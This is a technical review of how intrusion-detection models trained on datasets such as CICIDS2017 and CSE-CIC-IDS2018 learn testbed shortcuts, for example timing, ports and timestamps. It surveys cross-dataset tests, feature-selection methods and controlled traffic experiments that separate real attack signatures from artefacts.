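*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) removes suspect columns in stages from a version of UNSW-NB15, the dataset in which most attacks can be identified from TTL. It removes TTL first, then the packet-length columns, then the window sizes and the server's TCP flags. Scores on the same dataset barely changed, even with only 29 columns left. The paper concludes that the leak extends across many columns. That may be right, but the remaining columns could also describe the attacks well, and testing on the same dataset can't show which explanation is correct.

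### What has to match

A cross-dataset score means little unless each column has the same definition and unit in both datasets. Both datasets should also be made with the same flow meter and time limits, since these determine which pauses can appear in a row.

The attacks also have to be comparable, and the failed Slowhttptest attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 showed that a shared name doesn't guarantee this. Similar scans can also have different names. *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) lists the tools behind each class. The scanning program Nmap produced the port-scan class in CICIDS2017, but CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has no such class and includes Nmap under "infiltration". If a detector recognised those scans and labelled them port scans, the label would count as an error.

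### From CICIDS2017 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018

In other respects these two datasets suit the test well, because they share a flow meter and most of their attack tools but come from different networks. D'hooge and colleagues trained 12 kinds of classifier on CICIDS2017 and ran them unchanged on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On CICIDS2017 itself, every tree-based model scored above 99%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a random forest trained on all attacks at once had an F1 score below 0.20 in almost every setting.

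Detectors trained on one class of attack did better. The table gives the highest F1 among the three best models for each class, and two values where a class spans two days in the newer dataset.

| Attack class | Within CICIDS2017 | On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denial of service | 1.00 | 0.85 and 1.00 |
| DDoS | 1.00 | 0.97 and 1.00 |
| Botnet | 0.98 | 0.98 |
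| Web attacks | 0.99 | 0.43 and 0.38 |
| Infiltration | 0.91 | 0.18 and 0.43 |
| All attacks together | 1.00 | 0.72 |

These are best-case results, because D'hooge and colleagues varied the algorithm, the scaling, the amount of training data and the number of deleted columns, then ranked the models by their scores on the newer dataset. Someone without labelled data from the second network could not have picked the best models. The best botnet detector was trained on 0.5% of the data, while similar models with more training data found only about half of the botnet flows.

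The perfect score for password guessing is the most suspicious result in the table. The FTP attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 only ever reached a closed port, so no passwords were tried, yet the model still detected the attack. D'hooge and colleagues had kept the destination port, which could explain much of the success because FTP and SSH each have a standard port. The tree-based detectors for this attack stopped working when they deleted the five columns that the trees used most: the destination port, the timestamp, the client's initial window size, the smallest IAT and the forward packet rate. The other four columns could therefore also have contributed to the score.

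Many of the features at risk describe timing. D'hooge and colleagues list the 20 columns that the trees split on most often, and at least eight of them measure gaps, duration, idle time or packet rate. The reset count is not on the list. Deleting all 20 lowered the tree-based models' scores by at most five points within CICIDS2017, as expected when so many other columns can substitute for them, but on the newer dataset such deletions often ruined a model.

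Removing the top columns could also improve detection. On one of the 2018 attack days, a set of randomised trees did no better than chance when it used all the columns. Without the top five, which included the timestamp, it found 72% of the attack flows with a precision of 99.5%. Removing the timestamp helped because the dates of the 2017 attacks were useless for detecting attacks in 2018.

*Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) trained in the other direction, starting from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and again found that strong scores on one dataset do not usually carry over to another. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues also tested detectors that learn without attack labels and found that accuracy fell by 25.63% on average between datasets. This suggests that transfer is difficult partly because ordinary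 traffic differs between networks.

### Can SHAP pick the features that transfer?

Kılıç and Şengül (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried to improve transfer by keeping only the features that SHAP ranked highest. They sorted flows into eight classes, benign and seven kinds of attack, and trained a random forest and XGBoost on 80 columns of CICIDS2017. Addresses and timestamps were gone, but ports remained. Within CICIDS2017 both models had an accuracy above 0.999, and XGBoost reached a macro-F1 of 0.994. (The paper's abstract gives a macro-F1 of about 0.90 instead.)

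On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, macro-F1 fell to 0.127 for the random forest and 0.119 for XGBoost. Accuracy was still about 0.83, which sounds respectable until one compares it with a detector that calls every flow benign. If 83% of flows are benign, that detector also has an accuracy of 0.83. Its F1 for the benign class is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 0.83 \cdot 1}{0.83 + 1} = 0.91,$$

and averaging this with seven zeros gives a macro-F1 of 0.113. Both models had learned almost nothing that helped them name an attack in the second dataset.

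Reducing the columns helped the random forest a little.

| Columns given to the random forest | Macro-F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.127 |
| Its 20 highest-ranked | 0.166 |
| The 10 that also ranked in XGBoost's top 20 | 0.165 |
| Its 20 highest-ranked, without ports | 0.208 |
| 20 chosen by hand without SHAP | 0.122 |

XGBoost stayed between 0.114 and 0.119 whatever it received.

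The gain from dropping ports looks like the removal of a shortcut, as Kılıç and Şengül interpret it, but part of the gain may come from their preprocessing. Some port values were missing from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and they filled the gaps with zeros. A forest trained on real port numbers then had to classify flows to or from port 0, and dropping ports removed this mismatch. They also replaced infinite packet rates with zero, so a flow whose packets share one timestamp is recorded as the slowest in the table instead of the fastest.

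The evidence on the timing columns is less clear. The random forest's highest-ranked features were mostly packet lengths, byte counts, ports and window sizes, whereas XGBoost also ranked IATs and packet rates highly. Kılıç and Şengül do not mention resets when discussing either model's rankings. They suggest that XGBoost transferred badly because it relied on fine details of timing, but their own results count against this. XGBoost did no better with the ten columns common to both lists, which probably include little timing, given the forest's rankings. Retraining XGBoost on its top 20 features without the timing columns would have tested the idea directly.

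The forest's top 20 columns were identical whether Kılıç and Şengül computed SHAP on 400 flows or on 10,000. Both samples came from CICIDS2017, where a stable shortcut would rank just as consistently as a real attack signature, so this agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold on another network.

### When the artefact transfers too

Although a failure to transfer is a warning about a feature, a successful transfer does not prove that the feature is an attack signature, particularly between these two datasets. The same institute built both, with many of the same attack tools and a flow meter that left traces of the same faults in each. Rows of leftover packets after a FIN can appear in both, so a model that learns to recognise them in one may also find them in the other. A tool that sends the same incorrect header in both years will shorten its connections in both. Such patterns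 pass the cross-dataset test but disappear when someone uses another flow meter or changes a setting.

The test is therefore more informative when the datasets have little in common beyond the attack, but then the columns, meters and attacks are less likely to match. Recomputing the columns from both sets of captures with one flow meter removes part of this conflict, but not the part that comes from shared tools.

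### Letting a second dataset choose the features

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, turned the cross-dataset test into an automatic search for shortcuts. They built it for classifying encrypted traffic, for example by application or website, and did not test it on attacks. It needs a large training set, a smaller labelled "verification" set from a different scenario, and a third set held back until the end.

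1. Train a model on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
2. Use an explanation method to find the five features that matter most to the model.
3. Remove one of the five, retrain, and measure accuracy on the verification set again. Put it back and do the same for each of the others.
4. Permanently delete the feature whose removal gave the best verification accuracy.
5. Repeat from the second step until no features remain, then return the model that did best on the verification set.

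ShortcutCatcher looks for columns that a model uses heavily but would perform better without, whereas ordinary feature selection discards columns that the model ignores. For a table of 80 columns, it needs roughly 400 rounds of training, though Zhao and colleagues found that the worst shortcuts usually turned up early.

In the hardest scenario, Zhao and colleagues took the verification and final sets from later recordings and altered them to imitate another network. They replaced the IP addresses, shifted the clock values that TCP packets carry, and recalculated the checksums that detect transmission errors. The table shows the random forest's macro-F1.

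| Task | Test data from the training scenario | Final set, all features | Final set, after ShortcutCatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of service over a VPN | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 27 Android apps, recorded a month apart | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 25 Android apps, in two versions | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 120 websites | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Scores doubled or tripled on two of the tasks but stayed low. Zhao and colleagues consider the remaining figures a more realistic estimate of how hard encrypted traffic is to classify. When the later recordings kept their original addresses and clock values, the VPN score rose from 0.23 to 0.40, and scores on the other tasks rose slightly or not at all.

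The search also exposed a hidden shortcut in the two app datasets. The phones' software had left other hardware to calculate the TCP checksums, so every packet in a flow carried the same recorded value, which worked as a serial number for the flow. Because the apps were recorded one after another, ranges of these numbers corresponded to apps. The finding is somewhat circular, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, since the checksums stood out because the simulated move to a new network had recalculated them.

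That circularity matters a great deal for timing features. Changing an address in a file does not change when the packet arrived, so a shortcut based on the delay of one route would still work on this kind of verification set. The tests also used only header fields, which include clock values but not IATs or flow duration. And the search deletes one column at a time, so the verification score might not change until all the interchangeable timing columns were gone.

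*IoTGeM* applied a related idea to attacks on smart devices. It selected features with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, and scored each candidate set of features on a separate dataset. The features described rolling windows of packets instead of flows. In the final tests on other datasets, F1 was 99% for ACK, SYN and HTTP floods and for port scans, and 94% for UDP floods. These are mostly noisy attacks, for which a high packet rate is a plausible signature. The paper also reports 99% for one type of host discovery, a search for active devices. That test used a different type of host discovery from the same dataset, because no other dataset had a suitable equivalent.

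### How network delay can hide a real signature

ShortcutCatcher treats a feature as harmful if removing it improves results on another network. A real attack signature can also meet that description, because a model learns the feature's specific values in the training data as well as the behaviour behind them, and those values may differ between networks.

Suppose an attacker's tool guesses passwords over one connection and sends the next guess as soon as the server rejects the last one. A harmless program on the same network waits 100 milliseconds before each new request. If $R$ is the round-trip time, $s$ the server's processing time and $w$ the client's wait, the gap between one request and the next is

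$$g = R + s + w$$

(leaving bare acknowledgements aside). With a processing time of 5 milliseconds, the gaps on two networks are:

| | Round trip of 1 ms | Round trip of 80 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing tool ($w = 0$) | 6 ms | 85 ms |
| Harmless program ($w = 100$ ms) | 106 ms | 185 ms |
| Threshold halfway between them | 56 ms | 135 ms |

A decision tree trained on the first network would flag gaps below 56 milliseconds. On the second network, it would miss every guess, even though the tool still doesn't wait and the harmless program still does.

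A researcher can see this by recalibrating the threshold with a few labelled flows from the new network. At 135 milliseconds, detection is perfect again. The AUROC of the gap column gives the same information without a threshold. It is 1 on both networks because, within each, every attack gap is shorter than every harmless one. Recalibration should change only the threshold and keep the direction of the rule, because a model retrained from scratch could learn a new artefact from the new network.

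The other option is to use relative timing, by subtracting the round-trip time from the gap. The time from the client's SYN to the ACK that completes the handshake is about one full round trip, wherever the recording device sits on the path. Subtracting it leaves 5 milliseconds for the tool and 105 for the harmless program on both networks, so one threshold works for both. Subtraction is the right correction because the round trip is added to each program's own delay. Dividing by the round trip would give ratios of 6 and 106 on the first network but 1.1 and 2.3 on the second, so a threshold of 56, midway between the first pair, would flag everything on the second network. The correction also requires the captures, since a flow table does not normally include the handshake time.

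An artefact behaves differently. Suppose attackers and users run the same program with the same 100-millisecond wait, but in the training data the attackers are 80 milliseconds away and the users 1 millisecond. The gaps are then 185 milliseconds for attackers and 106 for users, so a threshold of about 146 separates the classes perfectly. The table compares the two situations.

| Difference in the training data | New network | Old threshold | Recalibrated threshold | Round trip subtracted |
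|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's tool doesn't wait | Everyone 80 ms away | Misses every attack | Works | Works |
| Attackers are farther away | Everyone 80 ms away | Flags every flow | No threshold works | No difference left, even in the training data |
| Attackers are farther away | Attackers 80 ms away, users 1 ms | Works | Works | No difference left, even in the training data |

At the old threshold, the real signature fails and the artefact in the last row passes. Recalibrating the threshold lets the signature pass but doesn't expose the artefact. Subtracting the round-trip time does expose it, and doesn't require a second network.

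Real networks are less regular, since delays vary within a connection and servers slow down under load. Added delay matters less for longer pauses. An extra 79 milliseconds lengthens a ten-second pause by only 0.8%, so if a slow HTTP detector fails on a new network, the cause is probably something else, such as a different tool setting or attacks that never connected.

Neither D'hooge and colleagues nor Kılıç and Şengül distinguished features whose thresholds had shifted from features whose patterns had disappeared, so some of the features that failed between the two datasets may have been sound. One of D'hooge and colleagues' results suggests this. How the columns were scaled hardly mattered within CICIDS2017, but it could determine whether a model worked at all on the second dataset, as one would expect if the typical values had shifted.

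### A new attack on the same network

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* instead kept the network the same and changed the attack, using the corrected CICIDS2017. It removed one family of attacks from the training data, set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would raise an alarm, and measured how much of the missing family the detector found. All four detectors found at least 99.9% of attack flows from families they had trained on. The table gives the percentage they found when the family was left out of training, averaged over five runs.

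| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

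Every detector found the DDoS flows, probably because the remaining denial-of-service attacks resemble them. For the other attacks, the results depended heavily on the model and sometimes on chance. The random forest found more than 80% of the port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, although only the sampled flows and the random start differed between runs. The botnet and web families had 221 and 32 test flows, and the paper draws no conclusions about them individually.

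The alarm threshold was a problem here too. XGBoost ranked the unseen port scans above most benign traffic, with an AUROC of 0.949, but detected fewer than 10% of them. The threshold was set at the score that only 1% of benign flows exceeded, and most of the scans scored below it.

When the experiment was repeated on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, average detection was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network.

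Testing a detector on a new attack family is different from testing it on a new network. Failure on the new family is not evidence of a shortcut, because even a perfect signature for port scans would not be expected to match a web attack. Success could still come from a shortcut, because the attacking machines, their route to the victims and the flow meter stay the same throughout. A detector that has learned any of these from the other families will also detect the new one.

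D'Hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Non-Metadata Contaminant Features in Intrusion Detection Datasets*, treat this kind of success as a warning. They trained models on one class of attack, tested them on the others, and looked for features that identified the attacks, excluding addresses, ports and similar identifiers. In each of six widely used datasets, several features produced nearly the same scores on every attack class, whichever class the model had trained on, a pattern the researchers call blind generalisation. Some of these features alone gave a balanced accuracy above 90%. A port scan and a web attack have little behaviour in common, so a feature that lets a model trained on one detect both equally well probably reflects something else they share, such as the testbed.

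The paper's abstract does not name the features, so it is unclear whether they included timing or reset columns. The delay example shows how a timing column could be one of them. If all the attackers are 80 milliseconds away and all the users 1 millisecond, a model that learns this difference from password guessing will also detect web attacks. Learning the ten-second pauses of a slow HTTP attack would not help it detect a port scan. Resets are less likely to be among the features in CICIDS2017, since they link port scans with refused botnet connections but not with password guessing. The method can miss a shortcut found in only one attack class, such as the connections that the Heartbleed attacker kept open.

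The random forest's 94% on unseen botnet flows could therefore reflect something it learned about attacks or something it learned about the testbed. Calls to a botnet's controller have little in common with floods, scans or password guessing, so it is reasonable to suspect that the forest relies on a shared property of the testbed. Testing the same forest on botnet traffic from a network where attackers and users have similar routes and operating systems would help to settle the question.

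## Can deliberately changing the traffic settle the question?

Researchers can build a network where attackers and users share the same conditions instead of having to find one. They run the same attack several times, changing the network delay, packet loss, server load or time of day between runs, and run benign programs under the same conditions. They then use one flow meter, checked beforehand, to compute all the rows. A pattern that distinguishes the attack from benign traffic under every condition is a candidate signature, while one that depends on the condition is an artefact.

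The order of the runs also matters. In CICIDS2017 each attack had its own time slot, so anything else that happened in that slot became part of the data for that class. Putting attack and benign runs in random order spreads such effects over both. Time of day matters only where other traffic shares the link, so a closed testbed has to imitate its effect with background load. Each run also needs repeating, because ten thousand flows from one run are still only one trial of its conditions.

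### Four cells instead of two

In the earlier example, attackers were 80 milliseconds from the server and users were 1 millisecond away. A dataset recorded that way contains only distant attacks and nearby benign visits, which are two of the four possible combinations of traffic and delay. The table adds the other two for three imaginary attacks. All the numbers are invented, and a benign visit is assumed to take four round trips plus 20 milliseconds of processing.

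| Flow duration in ms (invented) | Benign, short delay | Benign, long delay | Attack, short delay | Attack, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack holds each connection for ten extra seconds | 24 | 340 | 10,024 | 10,340 |
| Attack makes ordinary page visits | 24 | 340 | 24 | 340 |
| Attack makes 20 round trips per connection | 24 | 340 | 40 | 1,620 |

The original dataset has only the first and last columns of numbers, and there a threshold on duration separates the classes perfectly in every row. With all four cells, one can split that difference into two parts:

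$$D_{\text{attack, long}} - D_{\text{benign, short}} = \underbrace{(D_{\text{attack, long}} - D_{\text{benign, long}})}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{(D_{\text{benign, long}} - D_{\text{benign, short}})}_{\text{delay}}.$$

In the first row, the attack accounts for 10,000 of the 10,316 milliseconds, so long duration is a candidate signature. In the second, the delay accounts for all 316 milliseconds, so the pattern is an artefact.

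The third row is harder to interpret because the attack lasts 1,280 milliseconds longer than the page visit on the slow link but only 16 milliseconds longer on the fast one. The attack does behave differently, since it makes more round trips, but duration shows this clearly only when each trip is slow. The right correction here is to subtract the processing time from the duration and divide by the round-trip time, which gives 20 round trips for the attack and 4 for the benign visit on both links.

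A detector trained on the original two cells, with a threshold halfway between them, classifies all four cells correctly in the first row. In the second row it misses the nearby attackers and flags the distant users. In the third it misses the nearby attackers but raises no false alarms. The benign runs with a long delay are especially useful because they distinguish the second row from the third, but they are easy to leave out if one thinks of the experiment as a test of attacks.

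### Opening and closing the port

For resets, the condition to change is whether the target port is open. The rules of TCP predict the following counts.

| Traffic | Port open | Port closed |
|---|---|---|
| Infected PC calling its controller | None, if both sides close properly | One, from the controller's machine |
| Program checking for updates | None, if both sides close properly | One, from the update server |
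| SYN scan | One, from the scanner's machine, unless something blocks it | One, from the target |
| RST-FIN flood | One in every attack packet | One in every attack packet |

If measurements matched the first two rows, the resets in CICIDS2017's botnet class would be an artefact of the controller's closed port. The experiment would also show what that botnet's traffic looks like when its controller answers. Only the flood's resets are an attack signature in a single row. A scan of a closed port gives the same count as the update program, but the scanner differs in how many ports it tries.

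Server load could help explain the surplus resets in Wednesday's traffic. A researcher could test this by running DoS Hulk against a server with plenty of processing power and then against one with little, recording which side sends each reset. If overload is the cause, the server should send the resets, and they should become rare when it has spare capacity. If the attack tool causes them by closing connections without reading the page, they should come from the attacker in both cases. Overloading the weaker server with benign clients would then show whether the resets distinguish attacks from heavy benign traffic.

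### A tool for running the experiment

*ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates much of this work. A short text file specifies the attack command, the target's software, the processing power of each machine, and the bandwidth, delay and loss on the link. The software starts the machines as isolated containers, records the packets at the target, runs a flow meter and labels the rows. Nothing else runs on the network, so stray DNS lookups can't be labelled as attacks.

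To check ConCap's realism, Verkerken and colleagues ran ten activities both in ConCap and on two physical computers. The number of flows always matched, but the number of packets differed in seven cases. In repeated runs of SSH password guessing, both setups produced 680 flows, but the physical machines exchanged 30,935 packets on average and the containers 26,960, mainly because they combined acknowledgements differently. Verkerken and colleagues argue that such variations should not affect an experiment's outcome, but they might if the experiment uses mean IAT. If durations were equal, the lower packet count would raise mean IAT by about 15% with no change in the attack.

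Changing whether the guessing tool reused connections had a much larger effect. The tool produced 3,400 flows without reuse and between 578 and 680 with it. The comparison also exposed a bug in the Argus meter, which its developers confirmed and fixed. Researchers therefore need to check even a respected meter before attributing a pattern to the network.

Verkerken and colleagues then trained five kinds of classifier on SSH guessing from the corrected CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 datasets. These classifiers detected 86–100% of ConCap's guessing flows, and classifiers trained on ConCap's flows detected at least 98% of those in the older datasets. This is good evidence that ConCap's flows resemble the older ones. But all three sets of flows came from the same tool with its default options, so the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to that tool rather than features that password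 guessing requires.

They suggest pairing ConCap's attacks with benign traffic from another source. That is convenient for testing a detector, but it would bring back the original problem of attacks and benign traffic being recorded on different networks. To answer our question, the benign programs have to run in ConCap too, which it allows.

In their widest test, Verkerken and colleagues ran three recent software exploits under more than 320 combinations of delay, loss, corruption and duplication. Detectors trained on the two older datasets found fewer than 60% of the flows in every case, and usually fewer than 25%. The results are grouped by exploit, so they don't show how much delay or loss contributed. The exploits were also new to the detectors, which could itself explain the low detection rates.

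Flood also varied only the attack traffic, using DetGen, an earlier container tool, to generate web floods at 60 combinations of page size and bandwidth. In the most uniform cluster of CICIDS2017's Hulk class, 98% of sampled pairs were nearly identical, compared with 62% in the new traffic. Much of the original uniformity therefore probably came from using one page and one link. No published study appears to have run the full design, with benign traffic in every cell, for IAT or reset counts.

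### Changing the data instead of the traffic

An easier test is to alter a published dataset and see how a model's performance changes. Flood did this for four published methods. The results show what each method depended on, but none isolates the effect of inter-arrival time (IAT) or resets.

LUCID is a neural network that detects flooding attacks from ten features of each of the first ten packets in a flow. On CICIDS2017 it had an accuracy of 0.997. Flood replaced its 100 inputs with three (two packet-size totals and the flow's duration) and the network with a random forest, and accuracy stayed at 0.997. Removing failed handshakes raised it to 1.000. The test shows that results on this dataset can't justify LUCID's complexity. It doesn't show how much duration contributed, because the server's nearly constant reply size could account for most of the accuracy.

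The second method, AJSMA, tests detectors by altering the features of attack flows. On UNSW-NB15, its changes fooled the network they were designed for every time, other networks 79% of the time, and a decision tree 17% of the time. Flood instead gave the attack rows benign-looking values for protocol, TTL and round-trip time, and every model misclassified all of them. The models evidently depended on a handful of columns shaped by the testbed. (These are edits to a table, and an attack that needs TCP would not work if someone really sent it over UDP.)

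ADA adapts a detector to a new type of attack using 100 examples. With UNSW-NB15's "exploits" class as the new attack, it reached 0.88 accuracy, against 0.82 for an ordinary network. Flood removed flows that recurred in several attack classes, along with suspiciously predictive TTL and round-trip columns. ADA's accuracy then fell to 0.835, while the ordinary network's stayed at 0.82. When Flood trained the ordinary network for longer, its accuracy rose to 0.844, above ADA's.

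The largest fall was for CADE, which tries to recognise types of attack missing from its training data. Its developers had kept the timestamp column of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the attacks took place within narrow time windows. Flood removed the column and repeated the test on a corrected version of the dataset. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Attack missing from training | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, without | Corrected data, with timestamp | Corrected data, without |
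|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

The thesis's abstract mentions artefacts that degrade accuracy by over 90%. The closest match is the drop for infiltration from 1.000 to 0.054, although that is a drop in F1. Removing the timestamp can't fully explain it, because deleting the timestamp from the corrected data did not hurt performance on infiltration. The drop seems to require both the missing timestamp and the original errors in flows and labels. Flood describes performance as severely degraded in every setup except the original, which is true of SSH guessing but not of the other two attacks on corrected data.

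### Turning knowledge of an attack into rules

If researchers already know how an attack must behave, they can try to make a model learn that behaviour. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, wrote such knowledge as logical rules. For each of the first packets in a flow, usually ten, their neural network received the size, direction, flags and time since the previous packet. It also received the transport protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two addresses, an interval that ordinary flow tables leave out.

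A rule fixes the network's answer for a whole region of possible flows. For a port scan $x$, the rule was roughly

$$\text{elapsed}(x) \le \beta \ \text{ and } \ \alpha_i \le \text{size}_i(x) \le \beta_i \text{ for } i = 1,2,3 \;\Longrightarrow\; N(x) = \text{malicious},$$

where $N$ is the network and the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s are limits that the researchers choose. During training, an algorithm searches the region for flows that the network gets wrong and adds them to the training data. A program called a verifier then either proves that no flow in the region breaks the rule or produces one that does. If that flow is impossible, with a negative duration for example, a person narrows the rule and tries again. Some rules took more than 40 such corrections.

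One rule concerns timing. It treats the gaps $g_2, \dots, g_{10}$ before the second to tenth packets as normal if

$$10^{-6} \le g_i \le 0.05 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_{i=2}^{10} g_i \le 0.2.$$

A flow that opens with a normal handshake but fails both conditions must count as an attack, because some denial-of-service tools delay their packets to keep a server busy.

Flood and colleagues trained on denial-of-service traffic from CICIDS2017 and tested on other data, half attacks and half benign. The table gives F1.

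| Test attacks | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, generated with DetGen | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| SSH guessing, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FTP guessing, generated with DetGen | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The thesis's claim that rules improve accuracy across datasets by over 35% comes from the first two rows. The improvement is again a difference in F1, of 35 and 39 points. LUCID scored about 0.54 on both tests. However, the starting point was very low. If these are F1 scores for the attack class, a detector that flagged every flow would have scored 0.67.

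The content of the rules seems to matter. Flood and colleagues also trained a network to give the same answer after any small change to a known flow, a standard way to make networks more robust, and it scored only 0.58 on new data. But the study doesn't separate the effect of the timing rule from that of the others. The researchers attribute the success on password guessing to the short time between flows, which those attacks share with floods. A simple threshold on that time alone would have been a useful comparison.

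### When the rule is wrong

The verifier proves that a network obeys a rule, but it can't check whether the rule correctly identifies attacks. Suppose the limits in the timing rule are in seconds, and a user visits a website over a link with a round trip of 80 milliseconds. If the first ten packets include three round trips, one gap exceeds 0.05 seconds and the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, so the rule classifies the visit as an attack. A network trained on the rule and verified against it would be guaranteed to flag every such visit.

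Another rule, read literally, makes every flow without a standard TCP handshake malicious, including an ordinary DNS lookup. Both the paper and the thesis also give "benign" as the required label for Hulk attacks. This is almost certainly a misprint, but if the code had contained the same error, the verifier could have certified a network that labelled these floods benign.

Flood and colleagues checked their rules against data. The attack rules for denial of service covered 99.9% of the attack flows in training and all of those in the test set, but the rules they managed to verify covered only 66% and 83%. The benign rule covered 7% and 2% of benign flows. These figures don't include how many benign flows match an attack rule, which is the figure that would expose a bad rule. The benign runs with a long delay in the two-by-two experiment would provide that test for the timing rule, before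 anyone trained a network on it.

### Cost and realism

Every added condition multiplies the number of runs. Testing three levels of delay, three of loss and two of server load on both attack and benign traffic, with ten repeats each, takes 360 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is 60 hours for one attack tool. Flood notes that emulating two hours of traffic generally takes two hours. ConCap starts in under three seconds and can run experiments in parallel, but runs competing for the same processor could disturb the timing being measured.

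The choice of tools limits what the experiment can show more than its cost does. If every run uses slowhttptest with its default pause, that pause will still appear when delay, loss and load change, and it will look like a signature of slow attacks in general. The experiment therefore has to vary the tool and its settings as well, and even then the result covers only the tools included.

Laboratory traffic may also be unrepresentative in ways that changing the settings can't fix. Software that adds delay draws it from a distribution the researcher picks, while delay on a real link comes in bursts and depends on other users' traffic. The isolation that makes ConCap's labels reliable also removes the background traffic that a deployed detector would process. Flood considers imitating the full variety of user behaviour a huge engineering task. A controlled experiment can show that delay, rather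 than the attack, produces a pattern, but it can't show how often benign connections on a working network have the same pattern, which a detector's precision depends on.

Some researchers plan to combine the two kinds of evidence. Robust NIDS's *Datasets* page lists student projects to record traffic under controlled attacks and find out which flow features hold across environments, with the network operator TDC NET helping to check results against real conditions.
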